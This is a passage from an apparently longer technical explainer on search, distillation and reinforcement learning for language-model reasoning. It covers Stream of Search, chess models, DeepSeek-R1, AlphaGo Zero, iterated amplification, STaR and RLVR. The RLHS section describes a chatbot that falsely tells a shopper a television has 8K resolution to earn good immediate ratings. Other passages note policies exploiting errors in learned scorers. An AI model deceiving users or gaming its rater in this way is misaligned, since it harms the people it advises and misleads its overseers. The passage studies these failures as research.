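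## Search inside the model's own reasoning

In a tree search, a program around the language model stores the branches, compares their scores and chooses which to extend. The model can also do this work itself within one continuous text. It proposes a step, works out where the step leads and, if the step fails, notes the failure and goes back to an earlier point. To go back, it restates the earlier position and continues from there, with the failed attempt still in its context.

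### Learning from written-out searches

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) taught a small model to do this for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One puzzle asks for 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The written search lists five first moves, starting with 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30. It lists five continuations from that position, then jumps to another of the first moves. One of those continuations, 36 − 24 = 12, leaves 30 and 12, so a search that comes back to it can finish with 30 − 12 = 18.

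Twelve simple search programs generated 500,000 such texts as training data, and only 57% of these searches reached the target. The texts include the positions, the goal checks and the jumps, but not the programs' rules for judging a position. Gandhi and colleagues trained one 250-million-parameter model on these searches and another on 500,000 correct solutions without search. The first model solved 51% of new puzzles and the second solved 26%, although the first was trained on far fewer correct solutions.

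The first model has one advantage in this comparison, because its written searches use many more tokens than the second model's bare solutions. Countdown answers are easy to check, so the second model might have narrowed the gap if it had been given several short attempts.

The search programs solved slightly more puzzles on average than the model that learned from them, but they had the advantage of computing every new position exactly. The model had to predict each position, and made about two arithmetic mistakes per search. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points. The improved models also solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the twelve programs could solve, so they weren't only copying the programs.

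Written searches get long quickly. With five starting numbers, one search can take 60,000 tokens, but the Stream of Search model could read only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that Stream of Search therefore relied on guided searches, which are shorter but solve fewer puzzles.

### One chess model, two kinds of search

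*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) builds both kinds of search on the same language model. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on text about four games: chess, Chess960 (chess with shuffled starting positions), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, it writes the new position, the legal moves from there, a win probability for each and the best move. A single call therefore serves as the world model, the value model and the policy. On randomly generated chess positions unlike any in real games, the model wrote the next position correctly 99.6% of the time.

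In the external version, Monte Carlo tree search calls the model at most once per simulation. In chess, the search relies on the model even for the rules. It turns the model's win probabilities into a prior that favours the five best moves, and discards a branch if the model's output doesn't follow the required format.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating (Elo) | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|
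| None | 2923 | |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 rating points on average. The largest search rated 286 points above the model without search, which corresponds to scoring about 84% against it. Schultz and colleagues liken 100 to 1,000 simulations to the number of moves a human player considers, while AlphaZero used about 10,000 simulations. Search helped even more in Connect Four, where 100 simulations added 244 points on that game's own rating scale.

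The chess ratings are rough because Schultz and colleagues estimated them from games that included the chess engine Stockfish, whose ratings come from blitz. A model that takes six minutes per move is too slow for blitz. Stockfish at its strongest setting was also well ahead, rated 3474 with two seconds per move.

The internal version uses a model trained further on search trees written out as text, whose positions Stockfish had evaluated. The prompt sets how many moves to consider in each position and how many moves to look ahead. The model writes the most promising moves, the positions they lead to and the values of those positions, then carries the values back to the start, assuming that each side picks its best move. In one example, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After exploring its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

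The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and its playing strength rose with the number of tokens in the tree. Even the largest trees tested were small, with four moves from each position and a depth of two moves, which covers at most 20 positions beyond the current one. Schultz and colleagues stopped these games as soon as one side had a decisive lead, because the internal version sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions. Its ratings therefore aren't directly comparable with those in the table, and it is still unclear which kind of search gains more per token.

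Both versions depended on a very good teacher. The chess data alone contained 54 billion move values, most of them from Stockfish. No comparable teacher exists for ordinary conversation, and Schultz and colleagues leave open how to design a value function for it.

### Search learned from right and wrong answers

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can learn to search without training on a teacher's search trees. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained one, R1-Zero, directly from a base model that had only learned to predict text. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct final answers in the required format. Training then made the text of the better answers more likely and that of the worse ones less likely.

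Training with this reward makes checking and backtracking more common, even though the reward doesn't score them directly, because a model is more likely to reach a correct answer when it catches its own mistakes. During training, R1-Zero's reasoning grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens. The model tried alternative approaches more often, and at one point began to write "wait" much more frequently before rechecking a step.

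On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%. The finished model, R1, scored 79.8% after extra training to make its reasoning readable. The method needed a capable base model. In early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, answers became longer and more repetitive but not more accurate.

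R1 also adjusts how long it searches depending on the problem's difficulty, whereas in best-of-N someone has to choose N. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning, with fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

### DeepSeek's failed attempts with tree search

DeepSeek had also tried to copy AlphaZero. It had a model tag its reasoning steps, ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps with a trained value model, trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

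This didn't scale, for two reasons. Text offers exponentially more continuations than chess, so DeepSeek capped the number of extensions at each point, and the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model guides every step of the search, and it was also hard to train it to judge small steps well. AlphaGo had improved because its value model kept improving, and DeepSeek couldn't reproduce that with text.

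Rewards for individual steps failed for related reasons. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and it is harder still to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale. The policy can also learn to exploit errors in a learned step scorer, and retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more computation.

DeepSeek failed to make the model itself steadily better with tree search or step scores, but it gives no measurements for these failures and warns that they don't prove the methods can't work. It also accepts that tree search can help a finished model answer questions, and that step scores can help rank candidate answers.

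Later methods remove one of the obstacles, the need for a separate value model. *DeepSearch* (2025) and the learned-count method of Zhang and colleagues both build trees during reinforcement learning and estimate a branch's value from the rewards of the finished answers below it. The gains are small. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics competitions for models that answer without search.

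| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a tree (DAPO) | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| Best DAPO variant that encourages exploration | 23.9% | 53.8% |
| Ordinary tree search | 22.3% | 53.3% |
| Tree search with learned counts | 24.3% | 54.0% |

The better tree method beats the best method without a tree by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison in which tree-based training did about as well as GRPO, the algorithm behind R1. DeepSeek's conclusion about training therefore still holds, at least for small models on mathematics. These models gained more from tree search while answering, which also fits what DeepSeek reported.

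Researchers have made more progress on scoring, by judging whole solutions rather than steps. In the ByteDance study *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained a 36-billion-parameter model to judge whether a program solves a competition problem, using test results as the answer key. The share of accepted programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%. They then trained the model to write solutions, and it solved about 38% of a hard problem set, compared with 33% for a model that had skipped the first stage. The two models' reasoning was similar in length. The researchers attribute the gain to practice in judging solutions, which they say improves the checks a model makes while writing its own.

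### Revising an answer or starting again

A developer can use extra compute to extend one line of reasoning or to start several. Starting again can help because a long chain of thought can build on a wrong idea to the end, while a fresh attempt may avoid it. R1, for example, solved 79.8% of AIME problems with one attempt and 86.7% with majority voting. At least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the problems.

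Splitting the work into separate texts also reduces the load on hardware. ByteDance's team found that accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the reasoning length during training, but at about 100,000 tokens per answer, a single training step took four hours on 256 chips. Attention takes more computation per token as a text gets longer, so sixteen separate texts need a sixteenth of the attention computation of one text with the same total length.

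*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with sequential ones, where the model sees one or more of its earlier solutions before trying again. The experiments used Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and small models trained on R1's answers. With the same number of solutions, independent attempts did better in both mathematics and programming.

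The best explanation they found for the gap was that the models explored too little when working in sequence. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.97 in a sequence and 0.88 when independent. In one sequence, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same failing program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts. Independent attempts end with a vote or a selection, but giving the sequences the same final step didn't close the gap. The longer prompts didn't explain it either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at about 62–63%.

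The ByteDance study found the opposite. In its system, the model writes a program and then judges it eight times. If all eight verdicts are favourable, it stops. Otherwise it revises the program using the reasoning from one unfavourable verdict. On 456 hard programming problems, the results were:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Independent attempts, ranked by verdicts | 160,000 | 45% |
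| One sequence of revisions | 160,000 | 49% |
| One sequence of revisions, extended | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 sequences of up to 16 rounds each | 7.6 million | 61% |

Gu, De and colleagues held the number of solutions equal, whereas the ByteDance comparison held tokens equal, and models reason for less time when they are given an existing solution. Suppose a fresh attempt takes 60,000 tokens and succeeds 10% of the time, while a revision takes 20,000 and succeeds 6% of the time. Starting again is better per attempt, but three revisions use the same number of tokens as one fresh attempt, and if their chances of success are independent, at least one succeeds 17% of the time.

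Feedback probably matters too. ByteDance trained its model to criticise and revise, and each revision started from a specific objection. Gu, De and colleagues used models without that training and often just asked for another answer. But independent attempts did better than revisions even when they gave the models error messages from failed tests, so feedback alone may not be enough.

In the ByteDance table, the last six points took about 15 times as many tokens as the 55% result. Part of the difficulty was choosing the right answer. In a separate test with eight independent programs per problem, at least one program was correct on 54% of problems, but when the programs were ranked by eight verdicts each, the top one was correct on only 48%.

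*Parallel-Probe* (2026) found that, with a fixed token budget, accuracy varied substantially with the split between the number of chains and their length. Many chains reached their final answer early while a few ran much longer, so waiting for every chain to finish wastes tokens.

Companies already sell systems that combine several lines of reasoning. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits that system's results to reasoning about several hypotheses in parallel. Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 31.1%. Deep Think also ran code, however, which may account for part of the gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports 84.6% for the version released in February 2026. That version uses a newer model, so the rise can't all come from parallel reasoning.

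### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

A model that keeps checking its answer may correct a wrong one, but it may also abandon a right one. If each further round corrects a wrong answer with probability $a$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$, accuracy moves towards

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

whatever its starting point. With $a=0.10$ and $b=0.05$, this limit is 67%. On hard questions that the model first gets right 40% of the time, more rounds help. On easy questions that it first gets right 80% of the time, the same rounds make it worse.

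Real models do sometimes revise correct answers into incorrect ones. Gu, De and colleagues saw this in programs written by the small models that had learned from R1. They also cite two 2025 studies, by Gema and colleagues and by Ghosal and colleagues, as evidence that extending a chain of thought too far can lower accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports excessive reasoning on simple questions, but treats it mainly as a waste of tokens.

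R1 writes more on harder problems, which it would fail more often at any fixed length. So the higher error rate of long answers doesn't by itself show that longer reasoning does harm. A proper test varies the amount of reasoning on the same questions.

More recent results on hard problems show gains levelling off rather than a decline. In the ByteDance system, revisions kept raising accuracy up to about 500,000 tokens, then accuracy stayed roughly flat. When Google compared Deep Think with its rivals in February 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at very high reasoning settings, which suggests that long reasoning still helped on difficult benchmarks. This evidence is weaker because the comparison omits the same models' scores at lower settings. None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, and all come from hard problems, where the formula predicts the least harm.

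The risk depends on how a system treats its earlier answers. ByteDance's system keeps every version of a program and returns the one with the most favourable verdicts. If two versions tie, it returns the earlier one, because a mistaken criticism may have made the later one worse.

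## Training the model on the results of search

A developer can keep the gains from a search by training the model to produce the actions that the search found, without having to search again. The trained model makes better first guesses, so a new search that starts from them finds even better actions, which can be used to train the model again.

### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called this loop *expert iteration*. The expert is a slow tree search that finds good moves in particular positions. The apprentice is a fast neural network trained to imitate the expert's moves, and its predictions then guide which moves the next search examines.

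*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the loop as an approximate version of *policy iteration*, a classical method that alternates between estimating a policy's values and updating the policy to choose the actions with the highest estimated values. Expert iteration replaces this greedy update with a search that looks several steps ahead.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, write the training loss in a general form. With the usual choices for its two terms, it is

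$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{s}\Big[-\sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a|s)\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\;+\;\lambda\,\big(V_\theta(s)-z\big)^2\Big].$$

The sum runs over the states searched in this round, and $\theta$ are the network's weights. The first term is smallest when the network's policy equals the search's policy. The second term trains the network's value estimate towards $z$, which may be the final result or the search's own estimate. Setting $\lambda=0$ trains the policy alone.

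In the integral example, suppose the network gives the three openings probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The policy term is then 1.18. Training can lower it to a minimum of 0.80, which it reaches when the network's probabilities match the search's. The difference of about 0.37 nats is the KL divergence between the two policies.

Anthony and colleagues tested the idea on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. An apprentice trained on the results of a plain tree search won 87 of 162 games against that search, without doing any search of its own. A search guided by the apprentice won 97% of its games against the plain search. Distillation had preserved almost all of the plain search's strength, so the next search could start from about that level.

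### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known example of the loop is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that reads a Go position and outputs both move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. It starts with random weights and sees no human games. Training then repeats four steps:

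1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search behind each move.
2. For every position, the program stores how often the search visited each move and who eventually won the game.
3. Training on positions from the latest 500,000 games moves the network's probabilities towards the visit frequencies, and its value estimate towards the actual winner. The two terms have equal weight, and a small penalty discourages large weights.
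4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one, both using search. It takes over only if it wins more than 55% of them.

The last step protects the loop from bad rounds, because a new network no stronger than the old one would pass by luck only about 2% of the time.

The program also needs to keep trying moves it currently rates poorly, so for the first 30 moves of each game it picks moves at random in proportion to their visit counts. It also mixes 25% random noise into the network's probabilities at the root of each search so that it may try any legal move.

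After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. In a tournament where every program that searched had five seconds per move, the ratings were:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015), with search | 3,144 |
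| AlphaGo Lee (2016), with search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017), with search | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |

Without search, the network plays its most probable move. It still came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) rates the network alone as roughly equal to a human professional. Search added another 2,130 points, so training on search results did not make search unnecessary.

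Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Imitating people limits a network to their level of play, while search gets stronger as the network guiding it improves.

### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano arrived at a similar loop while looking for a way to train AI systems safely. In the first half, which he calls *amplification*, many calls to a model produce a better judgment than one call. In the second, *distillation*, the model learns to give that judgment directly. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he describes AlphaGo Zero as approaching a *fixed point* of a policy improvement operator, meaning a policy that the operator no longer changes.

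Anthony and colleagues' expert iteration optimises an outside reward, such as winning the game, but nobody knows how to write an accurate reward for most things people care about. Christiano instead wanted an improvement step that makes a policy more capable while keeping it *aligned*, meaning that it still tries to do what its users want. Repeating such a step, if one exists, could lead to a powerful system that is still aligned. He thought that letting a well-intentioned model think for longer might qualify, but that tree search for a simple goal in the real world would not.

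Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this into a training method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Suppose the question is "What are the largest risks in this hundred-page design?" A person breaks it into smaller questions, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answer. In the next round it can answer harder subquestions, so the person and the model together can answer harder questions too. The process uses no reward function. What counts as a good answer depends on how the person splits up questions and combines the answers.

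Their experiments used five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written program took the person's place. The model learned nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues note that these experiments do not show whether people can split up real problems in the same way.

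One reader of Christiano's post raised a good objection. Every game of Go ends with a winner, even if both players move at random, so the network's predictions are checked against real results. A tree of subquestions has no such check, so the next model can learn an error that the person doesn't notice. Another reader thought the hardest part would be making the distillation step safe, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the new model shares the old one's aims.

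### Keeping the correct samples

The simplest search to distil into a language model is to sample answers and keep the correct ones. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is now far out of date. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. They discarded every text whose final answer was wrong, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and used the improved model to generate the next round of texts. They started each round of fine-tuning from the original weights to avoid overfitting.

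*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the method as a filter followed by the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which is the negative log probability of the reasoning and answer given the question. Filtering makes the target for each question the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{p}\ \text{ if } y \text{ is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

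where $p$ is the probability that one sample is correct. This is what best-of-N with a perfect checker approaches as N grows. If the network could fit the target exactly, a single round would solve every training question with $p$ above zero. Real gains are smaller because the network fits imperfectly, and what matters is how well it answers new questions.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the correct answers without any reasoning gave 60.0%. On grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers alone. The model improved by training on its own reasoning, although people still supplied the answer key and about ten worked examples.

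### Distilling best-of-N

If the scorer gives a number instead of a verdict, a developer can sample N answers to each training question and fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring one. This trains the model towards the best-of-N policy, which a perfectly trained model would match with a single sample. With N = 16, generating the answers to one training question takes 32 FLOP per parameter for each token of answer length, and training once on the best answer takes another 6. Answering a later question with one sample instead of 16 saves 30. Ignoring the scorer's compute, the developer therefore recovers the 38 FLOP after about 1.3 later questions per training question.

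Repeating the process raises the effective N exponentially. A sample from a perfectly distilled best-of-4 model is equivalent to the best of four original samples, so the best of four such samples is equivalent to the best of sixteen. Five rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024, though the developer draws only 20 samples per question. In practice, each round of training loses some of the improvement, so the effective N will be lower.

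### Revisions and simulated consequences

A search can also improve a single answer by revising it. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a chat model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a written principle, and rewrote the answer to address the criticism. Fine-tuning on the revised answers trained the model to give a better answer on the first attempt. The method relies on the model's ability to detect faults in a finished answer that it did not avoid while writing it.

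Other methods improve the feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences of an answer before anyone rates it. It addresses a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. People usually give these ratings straight after the conversation, so the ratings depend partly on what the raters expect to happen, and the model can influence those expectations.

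In the main example, a chatbot advises a shopper who can't see the product details. The shopper's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Suppose the shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A chatbot that falsely claims the shop has one gets a good rating immediately, but the shopper ends up with a utility of −1.

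With *hindsight simulation*, a language model predicts what the customer would do and what would come of it before the evaluator gives a rating. The prediction can contain errors without rewarding deception, as long as it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. If the simulator is right 80% of the time about whether a television has 8K, and a purchase is rated +1 when the simulation shows the feature and −1 when it doesn't, then falsely claiming that the television has 8K gets an average rating of −0.6. This is lower than the 0 for honestly telling the customer to buy nothing.

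Liang and colleagues trained chatbots based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using a larger Llama model to simulate both the customers and the outcomes. Training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero, while training on ratings given after simulated outcomes raised both. The improvement carried over to general tests of truthfulness, although the training data covered only shopping. Most of these ratings came from a language model, but a study with human users also found that hindsight training led to higher utility and satisfaction. The trained chatbots run no simulation when they answer.

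Lookahead agents often gained little from their own predictions because the predictions contained no new information. In *RLHS*, the simulator has access to product details that the shopper lacks, so it can give the evaluator information that was not in the conversation.

### Written records of search in board games

Molfetta and colleagues asked whether search in one domain can teach a language model to reason in another. Their method, *Self-Play Search Distillation*, starts with small AlphaGo Zero-style networks, each of which learned one of four board games by playing against itself: Connect4, Domineering, a simplified Othello or Tic-Tac-Chess.

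In each position, an expert network runs 50 simulations. A program then turns the search record into a short piece of written reasoning. It states the chosen move, describes what the move leads to, compares it with the most visited alternative where the evidence allows, and may include one reply by the opponent. The program replays every line of play in the actual game and discards anything it can't reproduce. One in five examples is a question about the position itself, such as the number of legal moves. The data set has about 15,600 examples.

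The more successful way of training on this data is called *on-policy self-distillation*. The language model (the student) sees only the position and writes its own answer $y$. A frozen copy of the same model (the teacher) sees the position $x$ and also the expert's written record $e$. At every token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

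$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\,|\,x,e,y_{<t})\;\big\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The student therefore gets guidance on the texts it actually writes, including its own mistakes. Ordinary fine-tuning would show it only the expert's text.

To find out how much the search contributed, Molfetta and colleagues ran the same training with moves from a player that follows hand-written rules and doesn't search. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the share of games won on 15 board games that were not in the training data.

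| Model | Maths: before | Rule-based data | Search data | Games won: before | Rule-based data | Search data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 12.5 points on mathematics, although the training data contained no mathematics problems. The rule-based data produced 9.8 of those points and search added the other 2.7, so most of the gain must come from something the two data sets share. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so it may simply have learned to work through a problem and put its answer in the required format.

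Results from the other models support this interpretation. Qwen3-8B with thinking on, which already reasons at length, gained almost nothing in mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse. In games, training on search data worked better than training on rule-based data for all three Qwen models. Most of the win rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 games per test, so the difference between 35% and 45% could be as little as two games. The results are reasonable evidence that training on search records improves play in unfamiliar board games, but much weaker evidence that it improves mathematics.

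### When another round helps

Each round of the loop gains something from search and loses something in training, because the network reproduces the search imperfectly. If $S_k$ is the strength of the network alone after $k$ rounds, then

$$S_{k+1}=S_k+\text{gain from search}-\text{loss in distillation}.$$

The network improves as long as the strength gained from search exceeds the strength lost in training the network to imitate it. In the Hex experiment, the loss was close to zero. AlphaGo Zero stopped improving when the loss had grown as large as the gain. Its search was still about 2,130 Elo points stronger than its network, but according to Forethought, the network could no longer learn to predict the search any better. A bigger network might have learned more from the search, as the 40-day run had already shown.

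Forethought suggests that a similar loop could work for language models. A developer would train a model to give, without reasoning, the answers it had reached by long reasoning, then let the new model reason at length and repeat the process. But the loop might plateau quickly, take too long per round, or require a larger model each time. Earlier attempts are not encouraging. DeepSeek could not get its value model to keep improving in an AlphaZero-style loop, and extra rounds of Self-Taught Lookahead brought no gain on WebShop. Self-Play Search Distillation doesn't test whether repeated rounds help, because its game-playing experts stay fixed and the language model learns from them only once.

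**Scorer errors** can make the apparent gain from search larger than the real one. Consider again the scorer that is exactly right about 999 answers in 1,000 but gives the remaining, worthless answer the top score. If a developer repeatedly distils best-of-4 with no loss, a single answer from the model has these properties:

| Rounds | Equivalent N | Worthless answers | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
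| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 64 | 6% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 256 | 23% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 64% | 0.36 |

Training on the results of search accumulates errors in the weights, even when the search chooses among only four answers. The same pattern appears in *RLHS*, where chatbots trained on immediate ratings scored higher as their utility fell.

Checking the final answer can also let bad reasoning through. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were consistently worse. On addition problems, the written steps gradually became nonsense and the model stopped improving.

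**Missing coverage** stops the loop because questions the model never solves add nothing to the training data, and those it rarely solves add little. If a developer draws the same number of samples for each question and keeps all the correct ones, a question the model solves 90% of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time. STaR's basic loop ended when the model solved no new training problems, and GPT-2, an older model, could not begin the loop even on arithmetic.

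To let the model learn from problems it had failed, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer to each one as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and then trained it on that reasoning with the hint removed. On two-digit addition, one round with hints raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model had to master adding numbers of one length before it made progress on the next. Hints also raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%, but on GSM8K only from 10.1% to 10.7%. They contributed just 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems because the model could seldom work back from an answer to a solution.

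**Loss of diversity** limits what later searches can find. It can happen even when the scorer is perfect and treats all correct answers alike. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often to solve a problem. Each round, it samples four correct solutions and learns to use the methods in the same proportions. The four will often be split unevenly by chance, and the next round starts from that split. The probability that two new solutions use different methods falls by a quarter per round on average, from 50% at the start to about 12% after five rounds. Repeated copying makes the particles in sequential Monte Carlo less diverse in the same way. Once the model has lost a method, drawing more samples won't recover it, even if a later problem requires it.

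AlphaGo Zero's random opening moves and added noise counteract this narrowing. For language models, varied training problems may help. Molfetta and colleagues compared their standard data with data from five games and nine variants of each, 50 sets of rules in all, using the same number of training steps. Trained on the varied rules, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 39.2 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.6 when trained on the standard data, and played unfamiliar games better.

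The training method also matters. When Molfetta and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base directly on the expert's text, its performance in both games and mathematics peaked early and then declined. The same fine-tuning cut the win rate of Qwen3-8B with thinking on from 54% to 16%, mainly because the model stopped producing legal moves. Training on the student's own answers avoided most of this damage and kept improving Qwen3-4B-Base for all 1,000 steps.

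## What reinforcement learning adds to sampling

Expert iteration trains a model to copy the answers that a search selects. In reinforcement learning, the model instead samples answers to a question, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. In the ideal case, this produces the same policy as sampling many answers and keeping only the correct ones. Researchers disagree about whether it does more than that in practice.

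### The shared target

Treat a whole answer $y$ as one action, and let $\pi$ be the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning. A common objective for a new policy $q$ is its average reward minus a charge of $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence from the base model:

$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the objective behind the regularised update, with the reward of a whole answer in place of $Q$. The best policy therefore has the same form, the base policy times exp(reward/β), rescaled by a number $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

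$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

As before, the reason is that $J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$, which is largest when $q=\pi_\beta$.

Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the base model's chance of being correct. The optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $p=10\%$, the success rate rises to 23% for $\beta=1$, 45% for $\beta=0.5$ and 94% for $\beta=0.2$. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, wrong answers disappear, leaving the base model's distribution conditioned on being correct. STaR's filtering has the same target for each question. *Rejection sampling*, which draws answers until a checker accepts one, also gives exactly this distribution.

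The two methods use compute at different times. With $p=10\%$, rejection sampling takes ten samples on average for every question, and it always needs the checker. Reinforcement learning needs many samples and a checker during training, but afterwards a single unchecked sample should be enough. The trained model can also apply what it learned to questions that nobody can check.

Training a model on one kind of question can make it worse at another, because it uses the same weights for both. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) trained small models on competition maths and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 33% to 54%, but Phi-3.5-mini's fell from 21% to 13%.

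Many recent training runs also drop the KL penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, but when $\beta$ is exactly zero, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores just as well.

### Learning from checked answers

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests. In GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets an *advantage* that compares its reward with the rest of the group:

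$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set factor in one update.

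If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 92% of the time if each answer has a 1% chance of being right. RLVR can therefore strengthen only what the model already does sometimes, which is why some researchers suspect that it adds nothing new.

### Coverage before and after training

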